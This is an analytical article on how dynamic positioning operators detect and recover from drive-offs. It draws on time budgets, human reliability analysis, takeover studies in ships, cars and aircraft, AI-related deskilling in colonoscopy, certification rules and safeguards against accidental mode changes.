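Operators can sometimes recover from an incident without understanding it. *Characteristics of Dynamic Positioning Operators' Situation Awareness and Decision Making* (Øvergård, Sorensen and colleagues, 2014) draws on interviews with 13 experienced operators, who recalled 24 critical incidents. The incidents most often began with the environment (seven), the power management or DP system (six) or human error (six).

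The operators identified the cause during the event in only 10 of the 24 incidents, and learned of it afterwards in the other 14. In 19 incidents, they recognised a problem before the incident began, but in 9 of those they did not know the cause. They had expected the incident in only 5 cases. Yet they recovered from all 24, usually by controlling the vessel manually.

Written procedures helped make this possible, because operators could follow them when something was wrong even if they did not know why. In 18 incidents, the operators followed a set procedure. In three others, they found a more efficient solution that the procedures allowed, and in another three they deliberately broke the procedures. Those who broke them said they knew they still had enough power to hold position. The operators had not expected any of these last six incidents.

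The study can't show whether understanding the cause helps operators recover, because the researchers chose only incidents in which operators had prevented an accident. Imagine 100 incidents in which operators identify the cause in 20 and recover from all of them, but recover from only 28 of the other 80. Among the 48 recoveries, operators identified the cause in 20, or 42%. That is the same proportion as the study's 10 out of 24, even though knowing the cause almost tripled the chance of recovery. The study could also have found this proportion if knowing the cause made no difference.

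The operators were also describing events from memory, and people who know how an incident ended may remember its warning signs as clearer than they were. Øvergård and colleagues acknowledge that their interviews cannot establish whether awareness caused better performance. They did not ask which DP systems the operators had used, so they could not compare how well different screens showed a problem.

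In 19 of the incidents, the operators considered how little time they had. One operator found a more efficient solution within the procedures, but said that if things had happened faster, "I might have had to take it in manual".

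## How much time does the operator have, and how much is needed?

An operator on a drilling rig has to decide what to do while there is still time to disconnect from the well. Verhoeven, Chen and Moan (2004) expressed this as a time budget:

time available = time to decide + time to disconnect

The operator has from the start of the drive-off until the riser leans too far. In one example, the water is 500 metres deep and the riser can lean by up to 8 degrees. If the riser is straight, the rig reaches that limit 500 × tan 8°, or about 70 metres, from the well. In a full drive-off, the rig covers that distance in about 70 seconds. Disconnecting takes 30 seconds, which leaves about 40 seconds to notice the drive-off, understand it and decide what to do.

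The rig starts slowly, so it does not seem to be in much danger during those 40 seconds. If its acceleration is steady, it moves only 23 metres in that time, a third of the way to the limit. It covers the other 47 metres during the disconnect and is moving at nearly 4 knots by the end. An operator who judged the danger by the distance left would start the disconnect too late.

A slower disconnect can take up all the time available. On the rig that Hadfield described, where the crew took six minutes to discover that the rig was in manual mode, the riser came free about two minutes after the disconnect began. In the 500-metre example, a disconnect that slow would finish 50 seconds too late even if the operator started it the moment the drive-off began. Automatic disconnection can save only the time the operator takes to decide.

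Crews can turn the time budget into a distance by setting a red limit at which they disconnect whatever the cause. In the example, the limit could be at most 23 metres from the set point. The operator then does not have to diagnose the problem first, but the crew must disconnect even when the rig is drifting slowly and they have more time. At 0.1 metres per second, the rig would reach the red limit almost eight minutes before the riser reached 8 degrees.

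### More time in deep water

The same angle allows a larger offset in deeper water. The table extends the example to other depths, assuming the same acceleration, riser limit and disconnect time. It leaves out drag, which would give the operator somewhat more time.

| Water depth | Offset at 8 degrees | Time to reach it | Time to decide | Latest time to reverse thrust and see the rig stop before deciding |
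|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 m | 70 m | 70 s | 40 s | 20 s |
| 1,000 m | 141 m | 99 s | 69 s | 35 s |
| 1,500 m | 211 m | 121 s | 91 s | 46 s |
| 2,000 m | 281 m | 140 s | 110 s | 55 s |

The last column assumes that the thrusters can push back as hard as they pushed the rig away. Stopping the rig then takes as long as the drive-off has lasted, so the operator has to reverse the thrust within the first half of the time to decide. In 500 metres of water, this means within 20 seconds. An operator who acts later can still try to stop the rig, but has to start the disconnect before knowing whether that has worked.

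*Safety of dynamic positioning operations on mobile offshore drilling units* (Chen, Moan and Verhoeven, 2008) describes three barriers against an accident: preventing a loss of position, stopping the vessel's movement and protecting the well. Shallow water leaves so little time for the second barrier that the operator may have to go almost straight to the third. Responding quickly matters most in that situation, because disconnecting is the right response to nearly any fault that moves the rig that fast.

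In deep water, the operator has time to try to stop the rig, but the right way to do so depends on the fault. A thruster stuck at full power has to be shut down. If the position references are wrong, the operator has to stop DP from using them or take manual control. If someone has accidentally switched DP off, switching it back on may be enough. An operator who misdiagnoses the fault can use up all the extra time on a remedy that doesn't work, so a correct diagnosis matters more as the water gets deeper.

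### How long do tanker operators need?

A shuttle tanker has very little room, although it has no well to protect. Fiander gives its usual distance from the production vessel as 70 to 80 metres off Canada and in the North Sea, and up to 150 metres off Brazil.

Researchers studying tanker drive-offs divided the operator's response into three stages: information, decision and execution. In the information stage, the operator notices the unusual movement or thrust and learns enough to recognise a drive-off. To estimate how long the whole response takes, the researchers asked a simulator trainer for a judgement and surveyed tanker captains and DP officers. They also simulated the tanker's motion to find out how soon the operator would have to act to stop it within about 80 metres. Operators generally needed longer than that to respond.

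People may not be good at estimating how fast they would react in an emergency they have never had. But the response times in nine real drive-offs during offshore loading agreed with the estimates. If the estimates are right, even an attentive operator who does everything correctly can be too late.

Fiander's list of checks helps explain why operators take time to respond. The operator notices movement, which may be normal, and looks at the thruster displays. The feedback may be faulty, so the operator compares the displays with the separate thruster panel. The operator then checks the vessel's speed and direction, its distance from the production vessel, and what any alarms mean. If each of these six checks took five seconds, the operator would need 30 seconds before choosing a response.

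The researchers recommended either helping operators to detect and diagnose a drive-off sooner or giving them more time by increasing the separation, for example from 80 to 150 metres. Under steady acceleration, the time to cover a distance grows with the square root of the distance, so this increase would multiply the time by only about 1.37 (√(150 ÷ 80)). A tanker that would hit after 130 seconds from 80 metres would hit after 178 seconds from 150 metres. An operator who had 40 seconds to act at 80 metres would have about 55 seconds at 150 metres.

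An extra 15 seconds could still decide the outcome, since it is half the time Fiander's checks take at five seconds each. But a tanker that nobody stops also has longer to build up speed. In this simple model, it would hit 37% faster, with 88% more energy.

### Five real drive-offs

Fiander reproduces response times that Jan Erik Vinnem and Jayantha Liyanage of the University of Stavanger collected from actual incidents. Each incident began with the two vessels 70 to 80 metres apart.

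| Case | Starting distance | Operator acted after | Outcome | Time from action to collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 m | 100 s | Collision at 120 s | 20 s |
| 2 | 70 m | 80 s | Collision at 140 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 80 m | 50 s | Collision at 130 s | 80 s |
| 4 | 75 m | 30 s | No collision | – |
| 5 | 70 m | Probably 40 s | No collision | – |

Of the five operators, only the two fastest avoided a collision. If response time made no difference, chance would produce this result one time in ten. That is weak evidence on its own, but it agrees with the simulations and the physics, since a tanker that has been accelerating for longer is harder to stop.

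Fiander concludes that operators generally need to react within 30 to 45 seconds to avoid a collision. Five cases are too few to set a limit that precisely. The slowest successful reaction and the fastest unsuccessful one were only about ten seconds apart, and the time for the successful one is uncertain. The cases may also have differed in the tanker's load, the strength of the drive-off and what the operator did.

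In case 3, the collision came 80 seconds after the operator acted. This was a long time for a response to have failed, and it suggests that more than a late start was involved. One possibility is weak braking. Take a tanker that would hit after 120 seconds if nobody did anything:

latest time to act = 120 ÷ √(1 + driving force ÷ braking force)

If the tanker can brake as hard as it was driven forward, the operator can wait up to 85 seconds before acting. With a quarter of that braking force, the limit is 54 seconds, and with a tenth it is 36. Braking can be this weak when the failed propeller is still running full ahead, because the other thrusters have to cancel its push before they can slow the tanker. Fiander notes that on a tanker with two main propellers, running the good one astern will probably not stop the ship, because a propeller gives less thrust astern than ahead.

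The operator in case 3 may instead have chosen an unsuitable response, or the controls may have been slow to take effect. The table shows when the operator first acted, whether or not the action was the right one, so it does not show which explanation is correct.

### A simulated drive-off

Fiander also simulated a drive-off that started 72 metres from the production vessel, and waited until the gap had closed to 45 metres before acting. By then 106 seconds had passed, longer than the response time in any of the five real cases. Fiander put the rudder hard over and ran the thrusters at 100% to turn the bow away, then reversed both to keep the stern clear. The tanker narrowly missed the vessel. In a second run, with no action taken, it hit the vessel after 160 seconds.

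The simulated tanker was slower than the real ones, which started from similar distances and collided after 120 to 140 seconds despite their operators' efforts to prevent it. Fiander also knew in advance what the fault was, when to act and what to do, and thinks a collision would have been likely otherwise. Steering past the production vessel probably helped too, because the tanker did not have to stop. The time an operator has therefore depends on the chosen response, since it may still be possible to turn when there is no longer room to stop.

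The published speeds need correcting. Fiander gives 0.7 knots at 106 seconds and 0.9 knots at the collision. At those speeds, the tanker would have covered about 22 metres in the last 54 seconds, but it covered 45 metres. The speeds fit that distance if they are in metres per second, so the tanker was probably moving about twice as fast as stated.

In Fiander's simulated drive-offs, the first DP alarms came 9 to 12 seconds after the start. The thruster display is likely to show abnormal thrust before that, and the operator may hear or feel the machinery working harder. But if 40 seconds are available, an operator who relies on the alarm loses about a quarter of them before it sounds. One of these runs produced 12 alarms, and an operator who did not already know what they meant would have had no time to find out.

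A loading tanker, like a drilling rig, also has to disconnect. The emergency system stops the pumps, closes the valves and releases the hose and hawser in 42 to 45 seconds. Fiander says the operator must confirm the release before manoeuvring. If someone had started that sequence at 106 seconds in the simulation, it would have finished at about 150 seconds, ten seconds before the tanker would have hit. The second operator therefore has to start disconnecting while the first is still working out what is wrong. On some tankers, the release starts automatically when the tanker reaches its alarm limits.

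### Turning a shortage of time into a probability

Offshore companies use human reliability analysis to estimate how often people would fail at a task like this. The nuclear industry has used it since the 1960s. Norwegian research institutes, the oil company Statoil (now Equinor) and others developed Petro-HRA, a version for the oil industry. They used a drive-off of a DP drilling rig as an example.

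*Petro-HRA, a New Method for Human Reliability Analysis in the Petroleum Industry* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016) recommends drawing a timeline of the operators' response, because oil industry emergencies may allow only minutes or seconds. An analyst begins by describing the scenario and asking operators to talk or walk through their response. The timeline shows how long each task takes, which tasks people can do at the same time and which have to wait for others.

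*Petro-HRA* (Bye, Laumann and colleagues, 2016), a set of slides on the method, defines the two times that the analyst then compares. Available time runs from the first cue that action is needed until the harm would occur if nobody acted. Required time is how long the operators take to complete the task successfully. The available time is therefore shorter than in Verhoeven, Chen and Moan's budget, which begins with the drive-off itself. If the first cue on the rig in 500 metres of water were an alarm after 10 seconds, 60 of the 70 seconds would remain. The disconnect would take 30 of those, leaving the operator 30 seconds to decide.

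The comparison determines how much the analyst multiplies the basic probability of failure. The last column shows the result for a basic probability of 1%, chosen for illustration:

| Effect of the available time | Multiplier | Probability of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately helpful | 0.1 | 0.1% |
| Neutral | 1 | 1% |
| Moderately harmful | 10 | 10% |
| Very harmful | 50 | 50% |
| Extremely harmful | Failure is certain | 100% |

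The analyst also considers eight other factors, including stress, training, procedures and the design of the controls. Even a low level of stress from the threat multiplies the probability by 5, so the 10% in the table would become 50%.

These large steps make the result sensitive to small errors in timing. If operators say in a walk-through that a response takes 30 seconds when it would take 45, the analyst may choose the wrong row and be off by a factor of ten or more. Bye and colleagues warn that operators may strongly expect to succeed, or believe that such an event would never happen on their installation, and that both would tend to make their estimates too short. They therefore advise analysts to interview several people and, ideally, to watch crews practise the scenario.

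The drive-off analysis examined how the operator would detect the movement, stop the rig and disconnect in time. According to Hurlen and colleagues, the displays were generally good enough to diagnose the event, but the workstation was not well laid out for stopping the thrusters. The operators had no training for this event and no procedure for it or anything similar, so they would have had to work out a response during the emergency and then spend more time carrying it out.

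Paltrinieri, Massaiu and Matteini (2016) studied the same type of drive-off and also identified stress, lack of time, inexperience with rare events and the design of the controls as possible reasons for failure. Neither analysis counted how often real operators fail, so both are mainly useful for identifying what to improve. Moving the stop buttons closer or writing a procedure would save time even if the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

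The method has since been revised. Institute for Energy Technology's *The Petro-HRA Project* reports that a project funded by Equinor in 2020 reviewed ten earlier analyses and interviewed people who had used the method. The review and interviews could show whether analysts found the guidance clear, but testing the probabilities would require putting many crews through the same drive-off in a simulator.

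### Calling the master

Another way to measure takeover time is to ask people who have taken over from someone else. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* (2025), Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 ship masters about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. They treated the ship as automated from the master's point of view, because it had been running without the master until the call.

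The masters said that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. For routine calls they needed 6.1 minutes. In their most stressful cases, they took an average of 3.1 minutes and had 8.1 minutes available.

Some cases had no margin, although these averages suggest a comfortable one. Some masters said they could need up to 10 minutes in an emergency, which is longer than the average time available. The survey also relied on masters' memories, and its average for the time needed includes getting to the bridge. That average is more useful as a rough estimate of how long a master takes to reach the bridge and understand the situation than as a measurement of either part.

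Even a rough guide shows that a master who is elsewhere on the ship cannot help respond to a fast drive-off. In the three collisions among Vinnem and Liyanage's cases, the vessels hit after 2 to 2.3 minutes. A master called at the first sign of trouble would, on average, have arrived or understood the problem too late. The DP operator therefore needs the authority to act without waiting for the master.

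The survey also asked what helped the masters understand the situation in their most stressful cases. Of 37 masters, 27 said the officer's handover was effective and one said it was ineffective. For the bridge alarms, the figures were 18 and 11. An officer can explain what happened before the alarm and what the crew have already tried. On a DP vessel with two operators on the bridge, the one who was watching the screen can do the same for the other.

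According to other studies that Wróbel and colleagues cite, someone already in the control room needs about 20 seconds or more to take over. Twenty seconds would be half of the time available in the 40-second drilling example.

### Touching the controls and understanding the situation

Researchers have studied takeover times most extensively in cars, where they can put many drivers through the same event. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of drivers taking over from automation and found that drivers took an average of 2.7 seconds to make their first response, such as braking or steering. Drivers responded more slowly when holding a phone or another device, and faster when the situation was urgent or they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment.

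Drivers take much longer to regain proper control than to put their hands back on the wheel. In a driving simulator, Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds after the automation switched off to steady the car's position in its lane. Even a driver who is steering steadily may not understand why the automation stopped.

DP operators can also reach the controls long before they understand the problem. Pressing a mode button twice takes a second or two. Whether acting that early helps depends on what the vessel is doing. Cutting the thrust before knowing the cause gains time in a drive-off, but it starts a drift if DP is still holding position. An operator needs little understanding to start an emergency disconnect once the rig has reached its red limit, but a great deal to steer a loaded tanker around a production vessel.

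The results from cars do not show how long a DP operator needs to take over. A driver usually looks up, sees the road and uses familiar controls, and the car responds almost at once. A DP operator may first have to find out whether the vessel's displayed position is real and which station has command, and then wait for a heavy vessel to respond. Most drivers in these experiments had also driven by hand recently, whereas a DP operator may not have steered the vessel manually for months.

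## Do operators lose the skill to take over?

An operator taking over from DP has to handle the vessel by hand, diagnose what has gone wrong and know how this particular system behaves. A person can have one of these abilities and lack another. On the Skandi Foula, the chief officer had little experience of controlling swivelling thrusters separately. The crew of the drilling rig that spent six minutes in manual mode misdiagnosed the problem at first, but could control the rig's position once they knew which mode it was in. IMCA thought the operator of the supply vessel with the failed stern thruster lacked knowledge of the system, which set the thrust to zero when the vessel left DP.

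That operator may never have known about the effect, since the vessel's manual did not explain it. Hurlen and colleagues mention another operator who put DP into standby and forgot that it had to go through manual mode to return to automatic. A refresher course might have helped the operator who forgot, but not one who had never learned about the effect.

Incident summaries rarely contain enough detail to tell these problems apart. IMCA named human error as the main cause of six incidents in 2018. In one of them, a thruster failed and "incorrect operator actions" led to a drift-off. The operator could have misread the fault, handled the vessel badly or misunderstood the system.

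### What operators and trainers report

Several people interviewed by Hurlen and colleagues saw a risk that operators would become worse at manoeuvring by hand as automation spread. A trainer had seen operators from rigs who could not take over from DP and navigate manually. At the captains' forum, one DP operator said "many are not able to dock manually".

The same operator added that docking was getting harder because "the vessels are made for DP". If that is right, an officer whose skill had not declined could still struggle with a modern ship. We also can't tell from the trainer's account whether the rig operators had once steered well by hand or had gone to work on rigs before they learned to. Monitoring one position for three months gives little chance to keep the skill or to acquire it.

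Crews may also lack practice in working together during an emergency. Hurlen and colleagues cite research on nuclear power plants which found that about 19% of the teamwork skills operators needed were used mainly in emergencies. If DP crews are similar, years of uneventful watches would leave those skills largely unused.

### Nine operators in a simulator

Katakura, Saito and Takemoto, in *The Use of Simulators for the Emergency Response Training* (2025), tested nine Japanese DP operators with between eight months and nine years of DP experience. Five had attended a DP course. After about an hour of practice, each operator faced four tasks near an offshore structure:

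- A stern thruster failed during the approach.
- The wind rose to gusts of 10 metres per second while the vessel held position about 50 metres away.
- Both satellite references failed, and the operator had to move clear.
- The operator had to approach at short notice to collect an injured person.

All nine operators met the goals of every task except the one with the gusts. In that task, five failed to hold position for about ten minutes, and two of those five hit the structure.

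Both operators who collided moved the joystick the wrong way, commanding thrust astern when they needed thrust ahead and to the right. Katakura and colleagues also thought the operators had changed modes too late. One operator was a captain with three years of DP experience who had never operated the system alone. The other had eight months of experience and had not taken a DP course.

The trouble had started while DP was still working. All five operators who failed to hold position had the bow pointing northwest in a northeasterly wind, so the wind pushed on the side of the ship. Turning the bow into the wind is ordinary seamanship, and it would have reduced the force the thrusters had to counter. Only one of the nine operators used the capability plot, which can help an operator choose a heading, and that operator held position.

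Katakura and colleagues concluded that training, the time since training and experience all appeared to affect performance. Their results for holding position do not show this:

| | Held position | Did not hold position |
|---|---|---|
| Had attended a DP course | 2 | 3 |
| Had not attended one | 2 | 2 |

The operator with nine years of experience failed, almost nine years after taking an advanced course. Partly because of this case, Katakura and colleagues recommend compulsory retraining after a gap of more than nine years. But an operator who took a basic course in 2021 also failed, while one who took it in 2020 succeeded. Nine people are too few to show whether courses help.

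Neither Katakura and colleagues nor Hurlen and colleagues followed the same operators over time, so their work cannot show that anyone lost a skill. Showing a loss would require testing each operator at least twice, once soon after qualifying and again after a long period of monitoring. A comparison group who kept practising by hand would help separate the effect of monitoring from that of age or a different simulator.

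### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Researchers have tested pilots more closely. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots in a simulator for about five hours and took away different parts of the automation. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, but only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (which shows the pilot what control movements to make) switched off.

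The pilots' hand flying was mostly sound. While approaching the airport area without either aid, they strayed off course on 1 of 48 assignments and missed 7 of 48 assigned speeds and 5 of 48 assigned altitudes. Pilots who had practised recently did not do measurably better. They were weakest in the climb away from an abandoned landing, when a pilot has a lot to do at once. During that climb, pilots missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds in one of the two manual conditions and 2 of 32 in the other.

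The pilots had more trouble keeping track of the flight. Without the computer that normally does the navigation, 7 of the 16 misjudged the point at which to abandon a landing, 6 did not fly the published heading afterwards, and 3 descended below the minimum altitude. All but one could still tune the radio beacon, so they remembered how the equipment worked, but they failed to check the chart and work out what came next. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

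Casner and colleagues also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them:

| Fault | Noticed a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Flew by the false reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| Heading wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| All airspeed readings wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many followed the false instrument anyway. The airspeed fault resembles a DP fault in which all the references give the same wrong position, because the pilots had no correct reading for comparison. Fifteen pilots slowed down until the stall warning went off, and eight of them set it off at least four times.

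These results look like skill loss, but Casner and colleagues had not tested the pilots earlier in their careers. They relied on the pilots' own reports of their early training. All 16 remembered considerable training in navigating without the computer, and 13 remembered considerable training in dealing with puzzling instrument readings. An older experiment that they describe, by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), is stronger evidence of real loss. Those researchers trained pilots to proficiency, stopped them flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had kept most of their skill at scanning instruments and moving the controls, but had become significantly worse at recalling procedures and keeping track of the flight.

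If DP operators are like pilots, they will lose their skill at diagnosing problems sooner than their skill at handling the ship. But the pilots who kept their hand-flying skills had first learned them thoroughly, and Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for people with less initial training. The findings are therefore weak evidence that an operator who has rarely manoeuvred a ship close to a platform without DP could do so when needed.

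How a person monitors may also matter. Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose thoughts strayed from the flight more often tended to make more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow what the automation is doing keep their skills. But weaker pilots may also find it harder to concentrate, and one session with 16 people is not enough to tell which comes first. If the suggestion is right and applies to DP, an operator who asks why the thrusters are working harder would keep more skill than one who only checks that the vessel is inside its limits.

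### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

Some doctors now search for growths in the bowel with AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) examined how well such doctors did without it. After four Polish centres introduced the AI, they used it on some days and not on others. The team compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction with those in the three months after.

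The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before AI, they found at least one adenoma (a growth that can become cancerous) or cancer in 226 of 795 patients, or 28.4%. Afterwards, they did so in 145 of 648 patients, or 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall ran from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it.

But other changes could explain it. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres filled the free places from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, up from 795. Budzyń and colleagues allowed for patients' age and sex, but patients from the waiting list may have differed in other ways. The doctors may also have hurried, but the team had no data on how long they spent looking.

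Even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced, although earlier trials had found that AI raised detection by about 8 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials exaggerated the benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without AI. But another possible explanation is that the later patients simply had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered detection both with and without AI.

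Budzyń and colleagues also argue that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for reasons unrelated to AI. That argument applies equally to AI, because three months is a short time to lose a skill built up over an average of 27 years. The team's own explanation is that doctors became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. If so, they still had the ability but were not fully using it, and a reminder to concentrate might help more than retraining.

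Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), likewise cautioned against blaming AI alone. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?* lists seasonal variation as another possible cause.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it. This is close to the design that DP research needs. The measure was the share of examinations in which a doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

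| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio for finding a polyp after AI, compared with before, had a confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12. At the lower end, their rate would have fallen to about 23%, so Pedersen and colleagues cannot rule out a loss of around 5 percentage points. Budzyń and colleagues' best estimate was 0.69, which is outside that range, but the two teams counted different growths and their confidence intervals overlap. The Polish doctors also knew the AI would soon be back on, while the Norwegian doctors had to manage without it.

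DP takes away more practice than this kind of AI does. The doctor still steers the instrument and looks at the screen, and the AI's marks may even teach a beginner what to look for. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared just six endoscopists and found that those who had trained with AI scored better on quality measures in their later work. A DP operator who watches the system hold position gets no comparable training in using the levers. The Norwegian result is therefore weak grounds for confidence about DP operators' skills.

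### Do the most reliable systems need the most training?

Bainbridge claims that the most successful automation may need the most operator training. This assumes that people lack skills they seldom use and that training can supply them. The experiments on pilots support the first assumption for diagnosis and procedures, but much less for flying by hand.

Seven of Casner and colleagues' 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their regular airline training, but they handled the three faults no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suspect that such practice covers a few familiar failures and does not prepare pilots for others. Hurlen and colleagues make a similar point about DP, and propose teaching operators the principles behind the system so that they can reason through faults they have not practised.

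A reliable system can also be safer overall while its operators need more training. Suppose that 100 operators work for 20 years, and that training cuts the share of failed takeovers to 10%:

| Takeovers per operator | Total takeovers | Share that fail without training | Failures without training | Failures with training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One every 2 years | 1,000 | 10%, thanks to regular practice | 100 | 100 |
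| One every 20 years | 100 | 40% | 40 | 10 |
| One every 200 years | 10 | 40% | 4 | 1 |

These numbers are invented, but they show when the claim holds. Training prevents 30 failures when takeovers are rare, and none when they are frequent enough to provide the practice. When takeovers are extremely rare, the same training prevents only three. It may still be worth paying for if a failure could be as serious as a diver's death or a blowout. None of these studies compared operators of more and less reliable DP systems, so the claim remains untested at sea.

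### What keeps a DP certificate valid?

A DP operator's certificate from the Nautical Institute lasts five years. Before 2024, the Institute renewed it for anyone who had completed 150 DP days in that time. Since then, operators with 150 days have also had to either pass an online exam and complete a programme of continuing education, or take a revalidation course. Captain John Lloyd, the Institute's chief executive, said the change would "help ensure skills don't fade" and went beyond a "time-served approach", according to Offshore Engineer's *The Nautical Institute Launches New Requirements for DP Certifications* (2023).

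The Nautical Institute's *Certification and Accreditation Standard* (2026) phases in the continuing education. Operators renewing in 2026 need three years of it, rising to five from 2028. The syllabus covers position references, networks, power systems, emergency drills and lessons from past incidents. That should help with diagnosis, but an online exam cannot test whether someone can use three thrusters to hold a ship beside a platform, and the syllabus is too general to cover how each vessel behaves when its operator takes it out of DP.

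Time at sea still makes up much of the requirement, and a DP day can be as short as two hours. The minimum of 150 days could therefore represent 300 hours in five years. What an operator does in those hours matters more than their number:

| Activity | Does it count as DP time for renewal? |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a vessel that stays in one place | Yes |
| Annual trials of the DP system | Yes |
| Emergency handling by hand with only the thrusters left after the worst failure | Yes |
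| Other manual ship handling | No |
| Practice on the ship's built-in DP simulator | No |

The Nautical Institute says every trainee must be able to control a vessel manually, but it wants that training done in addition to DP time because the certificate is meant to show experience with DP. As a result, an operator can renew the certificate after five years of uneventful monitoring, while an hour spent rehearsing a failure on the onboard simulator does not count toward DP time. DP auditors, consultants and instructors can also count 150 days of their work in place of time at sea.

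Few of the logged hours will include a real emergency. Hurlen and colleagues cite figures for 2018, when 100 vessels reported 24 incidents in 238,301 hours of DP, or one in about 9,900 hours. If incidents occur at random at that rate, an operator with the minimum 300 hours has about a 3% chance of experiencing one before renewal. The actual chance is probably lower, because these figures leave out vessels that reported nothing.

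The standard also reproduces IMCA guidance on skill fade, which sets shorter limits. Operators who have not used a DP system for more than two years should take a refresher course or otherwise show they are competent. They should also complete 12 hours in a simulator or operate the system under supervision before standing a watch. IMCA advises treating a particular type of system as unfamiliar after three years away from it. For comparison, Casner and colleagues report that US pilots are not allowed to fly on instruments after six months of inactivity.

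All of IMCA's limits count the time since a person last used DP, not since they last steered without it, so someone who monitors a rig every working day will never reach them. IMCA does allow for this elsewhere in its guidance by listing long periods in one location, as on a drilling unit or floating hotel, among the reasons to consider refresher training. Under the certificate rules, watches during such periods count in full.

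## What has the industry changed, and has it worked?

The owner of the rig that spent six minutes in manual mode fitted a plastic cover over the button panel and banned all objects, including paper, from the DP consoles. DP operators also began joining more emergency drills, some of which include an unexpected change to manual. Hadfield does not mention any change to the "THRUSTER NOT READY" message that had led the crew to look for a technical fault. The cover and the ban made another accidental press less likely, but if the message stayed the same, it could mislead another crew in the same way.

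### Preventing accidental presses

After that incident, inspectors from Britain's HSE checked the mode switches whenever they visited DP vessels. Most of the vessels had been built without switch covers, and about half had since added them. HSE required the other owners to add them too, and Hadfield says they did so willingly. Owners usually glue the covers on, because drilling into the desk could invalidate the warranty.

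A cover stops a notebook or an elbow from pressing the button, but only on the panel it is fitted to and only while it is closed.

Another option is a confirmation prompt, which appears on the screen when the operator presses the button. The mode changes only if the operator confirms. Four manufacturers told NOPSEMA about this and other software protections, which were available on some systems, depending on age and model. One version puts the confirmation in a different part of a touchscreen, so a single clumsy movement is unlikely to both press the button and confirm the change. In the earlier example, with one accidental contact in 1,000 watches, a vessel protected only by a double press lost DP once in 2,000 watches. If only one contact in 100 also led to an accidental confirmation, the vessel would lose DP once in 100,000 watches.

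A prompt is less useful when an operator changes mode on purpose without knowing the consequences. According to IMCA, the construction vessel that moved 5 metres after a change of power mode now has a prompt for every mode change. An operator who chose that mode deliberately would presumably have accepted the prompt, and the vessel would still have been short of thrust. A prompt explaining that the mode could leave the vessel short of thrust would have been more useful than a simple request for confirmation.

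Clear-desk rules cost almost nothing, but operators need somewhere to put their checklists. Hadfield found several vessels with no suitable place for papers, and on one, the crew had fitted a shelf to the side of the bridge chair. The supply vessel that went into standby after a radio handset apparently hit the console had a similar problem, because operators had to lean over the DP panel to use the radio. IMCA called this poor design. The owner decided to fit flip-up covers and require crews to return the handset to its cradle after each use.

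### Making a change of mode obvious

If an accidental press gets past these barriers, the operator needs to know which mode the vessel is in. Manufacturers offer visual alarms, audible alarms and recorded voices that announce the new mode. A voice can alert an operator who is looking elsewhere, although it may be hard to hear when several alarms are sounding.

One oil company told NOPSEMA that it required an alarm for every mode change, intended or not. This prevents a silent change like the one on the Australian diving vessel. But operators will already know about most of these changes, so they may learn to silence the alarm without looking.

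Some Australian crews display a line showing the vessel's recent track. The line could reveal a drift even if no alarm sounds, as long as the position references are correct and somebody is watching.

### What Australian operators had fitted by 2018

NOPSEMA sent its 2018 survey to 14 operators of 29 drilling rigs and vessels. All 14 replied, covering 28 of the 29. Of those 28, 96% relied on a double press to prevent accidental loss of automatic control, and most had added another safeguard. NOPSEMA concluded that most were taking appropriate steps, and planned inspections where it found gaps.

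The survey is less reassuring than that conclusion suggests. It listed six kinds of additional protection, but three of them (audible alarms, visual notifications and a prominent mode display) only help after the mode has changed. A vessel with only these could count as having extra protection even though an accidental press was as likely as before. The operators were also describing their own equipment to their regulator, NOPSEMA, which did not measure how quickly crews noticed a change.

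Every respondent knew of IMCA's 2018 bulletin on accidental button presses, and 96% knew of NOPSEMA's own alert. Only half knew of a letter Kongsberg issued in March 2018, although some may have used other manufacturers' systems.

### Who should provide the extra protection?

Kongsberg's letter is almost certainly the one described earlier, in which a manufacturer defended the double press and left any further protection to owners. According to Hadfield, that manufacturer let owners choose between a cover and a software prompt, and preferred the prompt.

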